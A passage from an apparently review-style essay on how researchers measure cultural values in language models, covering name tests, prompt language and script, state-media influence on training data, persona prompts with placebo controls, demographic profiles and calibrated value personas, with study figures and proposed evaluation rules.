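Their second argument is that a name may be meant to measure how a person identifies, how she grew up or how strangers perceive her, and these can all differ. A name may be a good guide to strangers' perceptions even when it is a poor guide to identity. Gautam and colleagues endorse old advice from the study of names to draw conclusions about the kinds of people who give a name, not about the individuals who have it. A name like Min-ji suggests something about the parents' generation and social circle, but much less about their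 daughter's view of family duty.

Gautam and colleagues also have ethical objections. Classifying people by name often misgenders transgender people and leaves out non-binary people. A government can use tools that infer ethnicity or religion to find members of a persecuted minority. The errors mainly affect people whom the researchers' categories already serve badly, and Gautam and colleagues don't accept that studying fairness justifies this harm.

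However, they consider it acceptable to study what a model associates with a name, and marginally acceptable to draw conclusions about bias from invented people. They consider it unacceptable to present findings about real people that assume names reveal their identities.

Name tests can be defended as measures of how a model reacts to a name, whether or not the name accurately indicates a person's culture. Bertrand and Mullainathan didn't need accurate names, because their applicants were fictitious and they were studying employers. Similarly, an evaluator who sends a question as Min-ji is testing the model's reaction to a name that real users have. Names are also realistic cues. Few people state their ethnicity when asking for advice, but many sign an email or upload a CV, and other people have long treated them differently because of their names. If researchers stopped testing names, chatbots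 would still receive them, and outsiders would know less about the consequences.

This is a good defence of auditing how a model treats different names, but it doesn't justify every conclusion researchers might draw. If an evaluator compares the advice given to Min-ji with survey answers from South Korea and concludes that the model misrepresents Koreans, the evaluator is assuming that she is Korean and that her views are like those of people living there. The same problem arises when researchers use names instead of group labels in persona prompting, hoping for less stereotyped portrayals.

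The objections apply more strongly to chatbots. A chatbot that advises Min-ji as it would a daughter in Seoul has inferred a real person's identity from her name, which Gautam and colleagues tell researchers not to do. Pawar and colleagues accept that some users welcome culturally tailored suggestions, and they want models to state what they have presumed. Min-ji could then at least correct the presumption.

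### The same names in another script

Most tests use names in the Latin alphabet, although users may write their names in Korean, Thai or Chinese. *Through the Looking Glass of Multilingual AI* (Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo, 2026) tested whether the script matters. The study combined 100 first names with 50 surnames for each of nine ethnic groups to make 45,000 full names. From the name alone, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3 predicted each person's score in a maths competition and rated the person's authenticity.

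The prompts were in English, Chinese or Thai. The researchers tested the Chinese and Thai prompts with names in the Latin alphabet and again with names in the prompt's own script, so that the script changed but the language didn't. They ranked the nine groups by average score in each of the five conditions and calculated the rank correlation between each pair of conditions.

DeepSeek's maths rankings barely changed across conditions. The correlation between any two conditions was at least 0.90, and Chinese names always came first. GPT-4o-mini's maths rankings depended on the script. The three conditions with Latin letters had an average correlation of 0.94 with each other, and the two with Chinese or Thai script had a correlation of 0.97. The average correlation between the two groups was 0.66. In Thai prompts, for example, Chinese names ranked first when written in Latin letters but sixth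 in Thai script.

The authenticity rankings were less stable in both models. When prompted in Thai, DeepSeek ranked Thai names first if they were written in Thai script and fifth if they were in Latin letters. GPT-4o-mini ranked Thai names last in English prompts and first in Thai prompts with the names in Thai script, but these prompts differed in language as well as script.

Rankings can exaggerate small differences, because two groups with nearly equal scores may swap places after a slight change. The models were also given only a name, and a CV with maths results would probably reduce the effect. These were judgments of other people, so they don't show how a model would advise a user with the same name. Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo suggest that models may associate each script with a different cultural setting, but they leave that explanation for others to test.

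Even so, GPT-4o-mini ranked the same people differently when only the script of their names changed. An evaluator who found no effect from "Kim Min-ji" in Latin letters could not assume that the same name in Hangul, the Korean alphabet, would have none.

### Choosing and reporting names

An evaluator who decides to use names should first settle whether the study is about names or about people. If it is about people, the evaluator should ask them how they identify. Gautam and colleagues add that researchers can also decide that a study isn't worth doing. For tests of how models react to names, the problems above suggest some rules:

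- Publish the full list of names, with the source, country and period it came from, and the reason for leaving any out.
- Estimate what share of the group has the listed names, and what share of the people with those names belong to the group. If nobody knows, say so.
- Include names that several groups share, and mixed names such as Emily Kim, and report their results separately from those of distinctive names.
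- Use many names for each group, and match the groups as closely as possible on sex, age and social class. People who know the local naming customs should check the match.
- Report results for each name as well as the average. In the study by Pawar and colleagues, a small number of names accounted for a large share of the presumptions.
- Run the same questions without a name, and report both rates as well as the difference between them.
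- Write the names in every script that users are likely to use, and keep the language of the prompt the same when comparing scripts.
- Put the name where a user would put it, such as in a stored memory, a CV or the end of an email.
- Hide the names in the replies from whoever judges them, whether that is a person or a model.
- Ask about values directly, because a model that suggests Korean food to Min-ji may still give her the same advice about her parents as it gives Emily.
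- Describe the result as an effect of the names. "The model stressed family duty more often for users with these 30 Korean names" is a claim that the test can support, while "the model stressed family duty more often for Koreans" is not.

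## Using the language of the prompt as a cue to culture

Many users never give a chatbot their name. If someone asks in Korean whether to move home to care for their mother, the language may be the only cue to their culture. Evaluators who rely on this cue assume that a question in Danish elicits the values of Danes and that a question in Arabic elicits those of Arabic speakers. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) defend this choice as realistic because users seldom mention their nationality.

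The assumption is plausible because a model learns Korean mostly from text that Koreans wrote, so its advice in Korean might resemble theirs.

But the link between a prompt's language and a culture can fail in several ways. Some Korean text is translated and expresses the opinions of an author from elsewhere. Models also share much of their internal processing between languages, so a view learned from English text can appear in a Danish reply. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues report that models often give English-centric answers in other languages, although stating the cultural context makes the answers more local. Developers do much of the later training in English, which may override what a model learned from Danish text. Some languages are also spoken in many countries. Where Brazilians and the Portuguese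 disagree, no answer in Portuguese can match both. Dialect narrows the choice, but it is a cue beyond the language itself.

### Translating the question or naming the country

In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison between changing the language of the prompt and naming a country in it. They asked one Anthropic model, trained mostly on English text and on feedback from North Americans, the questions in their GlobalOpinionQA dataset, which has 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey.

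The model answered the survey questions in their original wording, then with the introduction "How would someone from [country X] respond to this question?", and then in Russian, Chinese or Turkish. For each country, the researchers compared the distribution of the model's answers with the distribution of people's answers, using a similarity score that is 1 when the two are identical.

By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. When the prompt named China or Russia, the answers became most similar to those of people in that country. Translating the prompt did not have this effect. When the prompt was in Russian, the answers were still closer to those of Americans and Canadians than to those of Russians.

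One survey question was whether people should be able to call publicly for violent protests. In Turkey, 57 per cent of respondents said the government should be able to prevent such statements. The model chose that answer when asked in English about someone from Turkey. When prompted in Turkish, the model chose the opposite answer and called free expression a fundamental human right.

Naming the country also produced inaccurate results. About 31 per cent of Russians said that sex between unmarried adults was morally unacceptable, but the model gave that answer a probability of 73.9 per cent when asked about someone from Russia.

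The comparison between the two cues was also uneven, because the prompt that named a country had the model predict other people's answers, while the translated prompt had it give its own. This difference may explain much of the gap between the results. Poor translation is a less likely explanation, because native speakers among the researchers checked the model's translations.

In *LLMs and Cultural Values*, Rigouts Terryn and Bulté (2026) gave ten models 63 questions from the World Values Survey and Hofstede's questionnaire in 11 languages, with and without an instruction to take a particular cultural perspective. Both the language and the instruction changed the models' answers, but the instruction brought them closer to people's answers than the language did. Combining the two worked no better than giving the instruction in English.

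Rigouts Terryn and Bulté had not expected this. Perhaps the language is redundant once the prompt has named the culture. Or perhaps it does help, but the models' worse performance outside English cancels out the benefit. With either cue, the models' answers still tended towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Wherever the models came from, they were fairly neutral on most topics and progressive on a few, such as social tolerance.

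Language alone was a weak cue in other studies too. In Wedgwood and colleagues' comparison of four recent models, asking in the local language moved three of them slightly further from the local survey answers. *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026) placed the answers of a system called JEV on a scale from 0 (the position of its American personas) to 1 (the position of its Saudi personas). Without a persona, JEV scored 0.08 in English and 0.06 in Arabic. In *CULEMO* (2025), a test of how well models predict people's emotional reactions, naming the country helped even when the prompt was already in the local language. It raised GPT-4's accuracy by 1 per cent in Spanish and 21 per cent in Hindi.

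### Does a better command of the language help?

If the language of a prompt is a weak cue to culture only because models are bad at languages such as Danish, it should become a stronger cue as they improve. Rystrøm and colleagues tested this in English, Danish, Dutch and Portuguese, with three sizes of Google's Gemma model and three successive OpenAI models, up to GPT-4o. Danish and Dutch should be good cues to culture, since most speakers of each live in one country.

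The researchers told each model to imagine surveying a group of random people about a topic and to write down the responses, rather than asking it for opinions. Another model labelled each response as for or against, which gave a percentage in favour for every topic. They then calculated the rank correlation between these percentages and the percentages of real people in favour, so a model scored well if the topics most popular in its imagined surveys were also the most popular in Denmark.

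Among the Gemma models, those that did better on standard language tests also had higher cultural alignment in all four languages. Among the OpenAI models, the relationship was positive in English, too weak to distinguish from chance in Danish and Portuguese, and negative in Dutch. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that language ability may improve cultural alignment only up to a threshold, which the OpenAI models had already passed. This is hard to confirm with three models in each family, because each release differed from the previous one in much more than language ability.

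Self-consistency, meaning how closely a model's answers on a topic agreed when the researchers asked again, was a better predictor of alignment. This is partly because random answers can't correlate strongly with those of any population, so a model that becomes more consistent will tend to score higher even if its answers become no more typical of Danes. All the models were less consistent than repeated samples of human respondents, especially outside English.

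The best alignment scores were only around 0.4, while most pairs of countries in the study correlated at between 0.7 and 0.95. Another country's answers would therefore usually have matched the local population better than the models' answers did, as in the tests by Khan and colleagues. In Dutch, five of the six models matched Americans better than they matched the local population, compared with three in Danish and none in Portuguese. Ambiguity about the country can't explain this pattern, because it would have lowered the match with the local population most in Portuguese.

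### Which places come up in which language

The language of a prompt can lead a model to mention a country where it is spoken without leading the model to reflect the values of that country's people. For *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) wrote 1,320 questions about culture, such as what values shape family life, and translated them into 24 languages. The questions named no country, and the prompt told the model to choose the place itself. Eight models answered, and GPT-4o-mini identified the places in their answers, with 98 per cent accuracy on a sample the researchers checked.

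Between 43 per cent (Command R) and 78 per cent (GPT-4o-mini) of the references were to countries where the language of the prompt is official. Beyond those countries, the models mostly chose Japan or the United States. Japan came first in five models and tied with the United States in a sixth. The pattern varied by language, with 10,560 answers in each:

| Language | References to countries where it is official | References to Japan | References to the United States |
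|---|---|---|---|
| English | 31% | 2,893 | counted as official |
| Russian | 36% | 1,423 | 657 |
| Chinese | 48% | 2,064 | 1,460 |
| Korean | 59% | 1,064 | 1,308 |
| Arabic | 69% | 504 | 396 |
| Assamese | 83% | 41 | 53 |

Prompts in languages with more text on the web generally produced examples from a wider range of countries (a rank correlation of 0.84). Someone writing in Assamese, a language of north-eastern India, would therefore get mostly local examples, while someone writing in English would often get Japanese ones.

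These percentages depend on the instruction to choose a place. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026) tested whose laws and institutions models refer to when a question names no country. Models reliably based their answers to questions in Chinese on China's laws and institutions. Their answers to questions in English drew on a mixture, and shifted sharply towards a single country, most often the United States, only when the researchers demanded a single answer. A model that picks Korea when told to choose a place may not answer as if Min-ji lives there when she asks for advice.

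The questions also ask for descriptions, and a model that describes Korean family values when asked in Korean has not necessarily adopted them.

To find the source of the preference for Japan and the United States, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared models before and after post-training, in English only. They measured how evenly references were spread across countries, with 1 meaning perfectly even. For OLMo-2-7B, whose developers publish its intermediate versions, the figure was 0.84 after pretraining, 0.63 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.64 after the final stage. The untuned models needed a differently worded prompt, which may account for part of the drop. Still, the drop fits the finding by Bhatia and colleagues that ordinary fine-tuning data can change a model's positions on subjects the data were not meant to teach.

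### When English fits better than Spanish

Bhattacharyya, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found in *Expressing Social Emotions* that English prompts produced a better match with Latin Americans than Spanish prompts did. They drew on earlier research in which 598 European Americans and Latin Americans rated how strongly they would express various emotions in everyday situations. Latin Americans gave higher ratings to emotions that connect people, such as friendliness, than to emotions that set a person apart, such as pride, while European Americans did the reverse.

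Six models rated the same emotions while playing a person from Mexico, Chile or the United States, 190 times for each prompt. The Latin American personas answered first in Spanish, to match the human study, and then in English. Each model gained a point for every human pattern it reproduced and lost one for every pattern it reversed. Switching to English raised all six scores by one to four points. Gemini 2.5 Flash's score, for example, rose from 2 to 6.

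Bhattacharyya and colleagues suggest that models learn more about Latin American culture from English text than from Spanish text, and add that many Latin Americans are bilingual. But their detailed results allow a more mundane explanation. Changing the prompt language changed only the comparisons between Latin Americans and European Americans, such as which group is more expressive overall. Patterns within a group, such as expressing positive emotions more strongly than negative ones, were the same in both languages.

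The original set-up compared Mexican personas answering in Spanish with American personas answering in English. If a model tends to choose lower numbers in Spanish, its Mexican personas will look less expressive than its American ones, and having both groups answer in English will correct this without adding any knowledge of Mexico. Having the American personas answer in Spanish too would test this explanation.

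*XL-SafetyBench* (2026), which includes a test of cultural sensitivity, offers some independent support for the explanation based on knowledge. Models scored almost the same on average with local-language prompts (47.48 per cent) and English prompts (47.54 per cent). Scores were 0.9 to 6.3 points higher in the local language for Spain, France and Germany, and 1.3 to 4.2 points higher in English for Türkiye, Korea, India and Japan. This may be because much of the detailed commentary on non-European societies, such as travel writing, is in English. The differences are small and cover only seven countries, so the paper treats the pattern as suggestive.

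### Advice in Korean and advice from an English-speaking "Korean"

Researchers who don't read Korean might ask a model in English to answer as a native Korean speaker. In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) tested whether this gives the same advice as asking in Korean. They put 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an online forum to eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. For each of 12 languages, they had the models answer translated questions in that language, then translated the answers back into English. They also had the models answer the English questions in English as a native speaker of that language.

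One person complained that her boyfriend always responds to feedback with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's answer in Korean suggested telling him she hoped he would not hear her words as an attack. When it answered in English as a Korean speaker, it suggested asking him to take responsibility and stop defending himself.

Across the 12 languages, the personas used more words associated with affection and belonging, but GPT-4o rated their advice as less concrete and less attentive to the other person's feelings. They also gave less help with planning what to do. When they had to choose between confronting someone, withdrawing and finding a less direct approach, the personas chose confrontation more often. The gaps in concreteness and attention to feelings were smaller for Japanese, Korean and Chinese than for several European languages, so a researcher who used personas as a shortcut could also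 get the differences between languages wrong.

The two conditions differ in more than language. Only the persona prompt mentions an identity, and a model told to be a Korean speaker may exaggerate that identity. Translating the answers into English may also have softened or sharpened them before GPT-4o rated them. Won and Hu don't claim that either version is closer to what Koreans would advise, since they had no answers from Koreans. They do show that tests of English-speaking personas are a poor guide to the advice Min-ji would get in Korean.

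Claude's replies also vary by language in real conversations. *Why AI behaves differently in different languages* (Tran, 2026) reports on an Anthropic analysis of more than 300,000 conversations with Claude from May 2026. Replies in Arabic were warmer, with more polite phrasing and humour, and replies in Dutch were franker about shortcomings. People who write in Arabic may also ask for different things than people who write in Dutch, so such comparisons can't isolate the effect of language unless the requests are comparable.

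### Chinese prompts and state media

Governments publish a great deal of text, and models learn from it. If a model speaks more favourably of China's government in Chinese than in English, the difference may therefore reflect government text rather than the values of Chinese people. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) investigated the influence of such text in six studies.

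UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say* searched CulturaX, a public collection of web text that developers use for training, for passages from Chinese state-coordinated media. About 3.1 million Chinese documents overlapped substantially with such media. That was 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents, but the share was 24 per cent among those that mentioned political leaders or institutions. Only about 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. The rest were elsewhere on the web, so blocking official sources would not remove most of them.

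The researchers then trained a small open model, Llama 2, on additional state-coordinated text. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80 per cent of its answers to Chinese prompts about China's politics were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Other Chinese media had a smaller effect, and general Chinese web text a smaller one still. The training also changed the model's answers in other languages, most of all in those with similar writing systems, which is direct evidence that training on text in one language can change the opinions a model expresses in others.

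Finally, the UC San Diego researchers put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and English. Nine people compared the answers without knowing which language each had come from, and judged the Chinese one more favourable to China in 75.3 per cent of cases. For questions that weren't about China, the result was no different from chance. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that models are more positive about everything in Chinese.

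In a wider comparison of 37 countries, where the press was less free, models were more favourable to the government when prompted in the country's main language than in English. Where the press was freest, the language made little difference. This is a correlation, and the training data of commercial models are secret. In Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs*, the researchers accept that none of their studies proves the case on its own, and they don't suggest that AI companies set out to please these governments.

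An evaluator who compares a model with survey answers could easily miss the influence of state media. If Chinese prompts bring a model closer to Chinese respondents on trust in government, the model and the respondents may have learned from the same newspapers. Some respondents may also be guarded with an interviewer. Either way, the score would improve without showing how much of the improvement came from text by ordinary people. A Chinese speaker in Malaysia would presumably get the same slant. However, the experiments deal with leaders and institutions, so they don't show whether state media also affect advice about ageing parents.

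### Separating language from translation and ability

If a model's answers change when an evaluator switches from English to Danish, the cause may be the values in Danish text, but it may also be an inexact translation or the model's weaker command of Danish.

The best protection against translation errors is to use the wording that survey respondents answered. The World Values Survey has official translations, and local collaborators translated the survey behind *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*. If no such translation exists, evaluators can follow Won and Hu, who generated 32 translations of each question, translated them back into English and selected one that stayed close to the original. The chosen translations averaged 0.928 on a scale where 1 is identical in meaning, ranging from 0.876 for Japanese to 0.976 for Spanish.

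A translation can score highly and still change the tone of a question. Someone translating into Korean, for example, has to choose a level of politeness that English doesn't mark, and that choice may affect the model's answers. Researchers can also ask the model the back-translated English question. If its answers differ from those to the original English question, the translation has changed more than the language. Using two or three independent translations would show how much the answers depend on the translator.

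A model's ability is harder to hold constant across languages. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that the quality and cultural content of models' advice changed with the language of the question, as did their accuracy on factual questions about a given place. Evaluators should therefore include questions with known answers in every language, and repeat the questions about values to measure consistency. If a model answers factual questions much less accurately in Danish than in other languages, a change in the values it expresses in Danish is hard to interpret.

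It also helps to check whether the answers moved towards Danes in particular. Noisier answers can drift towards the middle of a scale, which may bring them closer to many populations at once. A simple correction is

specific gain = change in similarity to Danes − average change in similarity to other populations

Suppose that switching the prompt to Danish raises a model's similarity to Danes from 0.70 to 0.75, and its average similarity to other populations from 0.60 to 0.64. The gain specific to Danes is 0.05 − 0.04 = 0.01, so most of the improvement is not specific to Denmark. For languages such as Portuguese or Arabic, the evaluator should calculate the specific gain for each of the main countries where the language is spoken.

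The most informative design varies the language and the stated country independently, including combinations that don't match. *Calibrated to Whom?* also varies the language of the instructions separately from the language of the question. For Min-ji's dilemma, an evaluator could ask in Korean and in English, with the user living in Seoul, living in Stockholm or giving no location. If the replies in Korean gave more weight to family duty than the replies in English, even for the user in Stockholm, the language would be having an effect separate from the stated country. The model might still be guessing from the language that the user is Korean. To test that, the evaluator could have the Stockholm user add that she is a Swede practising her Korean.

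## Stating a nationality or demographic profile

A name or a language leaves the model to guess who a person is. In persona prompting, the evaluator states the identity outright. The evaluator chooses some attributes, writes them into the prompt, asks a question, and compares the model's answer with the answers of people who have those attributes. A complete prompt might read:

> You are a 34-year-old married woman living in Busan, South Korea. You finished secondary school and consider yourself working class. Answer the question below as this woman would.
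>
> Do you agree that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents?
>
> 1 = agree strongly, 2 = agree, 3 = neither agree nor disagree, 4 = disagree, 5 = disagree strongly
>
> Reply with one number and no explanation.

Many prompts are shorter. To get Thai answers, Tao and colleagues described the respondent only as an average human being "born in Thailand and living in Thailand".

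The evaluator can then compare the model's answer with that of one real woman from Busan who fits this profile, or run many personas and compare the spread of their answers with the spread across a whole group. A model can do well on one comparison and badly on the other.

### Copying real survey respondents

*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) took the first approach. It based each persona on a World Values Survey participant in Egypt or the United States, using the same six attributes as the prompt above: region, sex, age, social class, education and marital status. It kept only participants who matched someone in the other country on the five attributes other than region, which left 303 personas per country. Four models, all now old, answered 30 of the survey's questions as each persona, in English and in Arabic.

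The main score was the share of answers that exactly matched the real participant's. The researchers dropped a question if the matched Egyptian and American had given the same answer, so a model that ignored the country could be right about at most one of them on each remaining question. Averaged over models and languages, the personas matched 33.8 per cent of the Americans' answers and 27.0 per cent of the Egyptians'. Their answers were also closer to those of people of higher social class and education, much like the default answers in the European study by Wightman and colleagues.

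To improve the Egyptian personas, the researchers used what they call anthropological prompting. They told the model to reason like an anthropologist after long fieldwork, considering how insiders and outsiders see a practice and how a person's circumstances and experience shape their views. With GPT-3.5 and English prompts, exact matches rose from 24.4 to 28.4 per cent.

That gain may come mostly from letting the model reason before answering, not from the anthropological framing. The ordinary persona prompt asked only for a number, and no condition tested reasoning without the anthropological framing. Both prompts also included a persona, so the comparison doesn't show how much the persona itself contributed.

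### Why a persona needs a placebo

Suppose an evaluator changes "Egypt" to "Japan" in a prompt and 30 of 100 answers change. Some of those changes may not reflect different pictures of Egyptians and Japanese people, because models also react to irrelevant details, as the tests of option order showed. If changing the persona's house number from 14 to 44 alters 25 answers, most of the 30 may have nothing to do with culture. Drug trials face a similar problem, because some patients improve after taking any pill, so researchers give one group a placebo.

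Mukherjee, Adilazuarda and colleagues (2024) ran such a control in *Cultural Conditioning or Placebo?*. They described a person by one of nine attributes. Four were cultural (country, name, favourite food and the word used for a relative), and five were placebos (a disease, a hobby, a favourite programming language, a favourite planet and a house number). Each attribute had 30 values and five wordings. Four models answered 50 questions from each of four datasets. Two datasets, on etiquette and culturally dependent inferences, should be sensitive to culture. The other two covered school and college science and common-sense ethics, where the person's background should matter little or not at all.

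A model that responded to the cultural meaning of the cues would change its answers most when a prompt paired a cultural attribute with a cultural question. Only GPT-4 did this. On every dataset, the answers from Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-3.5 varied as much with the placebos as with the cultural attributes.

One weakness of the test is that it measures how much the answers vary, not whether they move closer to people's answers. A country label that brought them closer could therefore look no better than a house number that changed them haphazardly. Some of the cultural cues were also weak. The example name for Germany was Chiara, which a model could reasonably take for Italian. In the published version, Mukherjee and colleagues add that some of the supposedly neutral datasets contain a fair number of culturally sensitive questions. They also limit their conclusion to models that are unstable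 when given arbitrary cues, which fits the results better because the strongest model passed the test.

*Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) also used a placebo. It had GPT-4o and Claude rate how polite or offensive texts were, sometimes as a person of a given age, gender or race and sometimes as someone who "lives in house number 5". Adding a placebo changed the ratings, in some cases more than adding a demographic label did. But changing the placebo value made no notable difference, whereas changing the demographic label had more systematic effects. Comparing a persona with no persona therefore mixes the effect of adding any description with the effect of the particular identity, and only the latter is evidence of how the model represents a group.

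### One identity in nine formats

The evaluator also has to decide how to phrase the identity. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, sampled 47 papers and found that their prompts varied in two main ways: how they gave the model its role, and how they conveyed the person's group. Three options for each make nine formats, illustrated here with a Hispanic woman:

| | By name | By description | By category |
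|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction | You are Ms Hernandez | You are a Hispanic woman | You are a person of race "Hispanic" and gender "female" |
| Third person | Think of Ms Hernandez | Think of a Hispanic woman | Think of a person of race "Hispanic" and gender "female" |
| Interview | The persona gives her name when asked | The persona describes herself when asked | The persona states her race and gender when asked |

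Lutz and colleagues tried all nine on five open models, with 15 combinations of race or ethnicity and gender. The models wrote self-descriptions and short social media profiles as each persona. For eight of the groups, they also answered 100 questions from OpinionQA, the collection of American polls, and the researchers measured how far these answers were from the real group's.

To detect stereotyping, the researchers counted words that a group's personas used significantly more often than White or male personas did, and checked how similar the texts within each group were. Nonbinary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas were the most stereotyped by these measures. Although every prompt was in English, up to 10.5 per cent of the texts by Hispanic personas were not, compared with at most 0.8 per cent for other racial and ethnic groups.

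The interview format and names both reduced stereotyping, brought survey answers closer to people's, and narrowed the gaps between groups. Lutz and colleagues suspect that explicit labels trigger stereotypes because training text often uses them to make claims about groups. Another possible explanation is that a surname is a weaker cue. If "Ms Hernandez" only weakly signals that a woman is Hispanic, the model's text about her will be less distinctive, and the stereotype count will fall even if the model's stereotypes of Hispanic women are unchanged. The better survey answers are some evidence against this explanation, since a model that ignored the group should miss real differences of opinion. But a weaker cue could also improve the answers by making the model exaggerate those differences less.

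Model size was no protection. The small OLMo-2-7B simulated the groups best, and Llama-3.3-70B was among the less effective models.

### Which groups a profile helps

An average improvement can hide opposite effects on different groups. Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Demographic*, looked for such effects in 23 open models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. They used ratings from 971 people, who had judged how intimate tweets, how offensive Reddit comments and how polite work emails were, each on a five-point scale. The models rated the same texts with no profile, with one attribute (gender, age, race or education), and with two.

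The researchers scored similarity from 0 to 1, using the same distance measure as OpinionQA. They defined a profile's effect as the change in similarity to the group it named. A negative effect means, for instance, that telling a model to answer as a Black person made its ratings less like those of Black raters.

Without a profile, most of the models matched White raters better than Black or Asian ones, and overall they were closest to people with a college degree. Adding a profile to instruction-trained models had almost no effect on average, but it improved the match for White people, men, and people with a college degree or only a high-school education, and worsened it for women, Asian people, Black people and people with graduate degrees. The largest loss for a single attribute was 0.033, for Black raters. On offensiveness alone, the loss was 0.074 for Black raters and 0.087 for Black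 women. On a five-point scale, a loss of 0.087 is equivalent to moving about a third of the answers one step further from the group's.

Occhipinti and colleagues describe this as helping majority groups and hurting minority groups, which fits race better than education. For offensiveness, they also compared how far each group's average rating differs from everyone's with how far the profile moved the models' ratings (on a scale from 0 to 1):

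| Group | Real difference from the average | Shift caused by the profile |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Men | +0.006 | −0.004 |
| Women | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Women rated the comments almost exactly as everyone else did, but the models predicted that women would find them more offensive. For Black raters, the models predicted the direction of the difference correctly and overestimated its size by about half.

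Exaggeration alone can't explain the loss. A model that started at the overall average, 0.052 below Black raters, and moved up by 0.080 would finish 0.028 above them, closer than it began. The starting point must matter too, and the researchers' other results support this. Raising offensiveness ratings moved the instruction-trained models further from human ratings in general, while raising politeness ratings, which had been too low, moved them closer. A profile can therefore improve a score by correcting an error unrelated to the group.

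Versions of the same models without instruction training did better for every group when given a profile, which suggests that this training is a source of the unevenness. The study covers American-style demographic categories and ratings of English texts, so it doesn't show that labels such as "Korean" or "Egyptian" would fail in the same way. Its results agree with *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, 2025), which found that such profiles gave no consistent improvement and sometimes made results worse.

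### When more detail makes the match worse

An evaluator who finds "a woman" too vague might add her age, education, income and religion. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim, 2026) tested whether this helps by trying every possible combination of the attributes in five datasets, each of which recorded five to nine. Five small open models predicted how a person with those attributes would judge a text. For four of the tasks, the researchers measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

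Agreement usually peaked with one to three attributes, and never with the full set. On toxic comments, Mistral's agreement was 0.276 without a profile and 0.323 with only sexual orientation or gender identity and political affiliation. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no profile. Adding race lowered Llama's agreement from 0.349 to 0.252 and DeepSeek's from 0.244 to 0.101. Llama's best prompts for identifying emotions did have four or five attributes, but the gain was only about one percentage point.

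Luck explains part of this pattern. Eight attributes give 56 possible sets of three but only one set of eight, and the best of 56 prompts is much more likely to score well by chance than a single prompt is. Luck can't explain all of it, since there are 70 sets of four and those did not usually do best. On toxic comments, the full profile was also significantly worse than the best smaller one for most models.

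An evaluator can't easily tell in advance which attributes to keep. The attributes that best explained disagreement among the human raters were no more likely than others to improve the models' predictions. Kamruzzaman and colleagues propose that an attribute helps when its subgroups react to the same words in similar ways, and fails when subgroups such as men and women react in opposite ways, because no single prompt can match both. But a prompt that describes a woman only has to match women. The correlations behind the proposal are also based on as few as five attributes, so testing each attribute on the task at hand is better.

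### When the persona should make no difference

A third study from 2026 seems to show that personas barely matter. In *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote 296 questions about the customs of the Igbo, a people of southern Nigeria, and native speakers checked every question. Eight models answered them in multiple-choice form, both with no persona and as ten different people. These were five types of person, such as a professor, a teenage boy and a married woman, with one of each type from each of two Igbo states. For the two models the study calls frontier models, accuracy differed by at most 0.8 percentage points between the best and worst personas.

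That figure provides little evidence about whether personas can change the values a model expresses, because every question had one correct answer, whoever was answering. A kola nut that breaks into five pieces means the same thing for a professor and a teenager, so a model that knew the answers should show no gap. The two models tested, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are also far from the frontier now.

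The comparison with no persona is more informative. All ten personas improved Llama 3.1 8B's score, by 8.1 to 12.8 points, and lowered that of AfriqueQwen, a model trained on African data, by five or six. Because the effect on each model was similar across personas, it probably came from having a description at all, rather than from its content. A placebo description would reveal this kind of effect. Uzor and colleagues suggest that the personas prompted Llama to answer more carefully.

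### Describing values instead of membership

A nationality is useful in a prompt only as a clue to what someone thinks, so an alternative is to tell the model that directly. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, did this for nine countries near the edges of the Inglehart–Welzel map, such as Japan, Ghana and Sweden, and for the United Kingdom.

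The researchers sampled real respondents from each country and turned their answers to the survey items behind the map into short descriptions, or personas. For example, if a respondent said that God was very important in her life, her persona included a sentence about this. The model answered 35 other questions from the survey as each persona, and the researchers averaged the results to estimate the country's answers. They compared this method with three other prompts: one that asked for a typical human's answers, one that named the country, and one that gave a demographic profile.

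Across 12 models, including versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3, the value personas had the lowest error for most pairs of model and country. The improvement was greatest for countries that training data tends to underrepresent, such as Ghana. Adding nationality helped demographic personas a lot but value personas only a little, which suggests that the values already provided most of the information that nationality would have added. Describing the survey answers in sentences worked much better than giving the model the raw answers as examples.

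The personas' answers were still less varied than people's, so the researchers added the calibration step in the title. The usual way to spread out a model's answers is to flatten its probabilities, but this drags the average towards the middle of the scale. If a model gives probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.25 and 0.60 to options 1 to 4, its average is 3.4. Taking the square root of each probability and rescaling them lowers the average to 3.0. Abels and colleagues correct for this with

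new probability of option k ∝ (old probability)^(1/T) × exp(β × value of option k)

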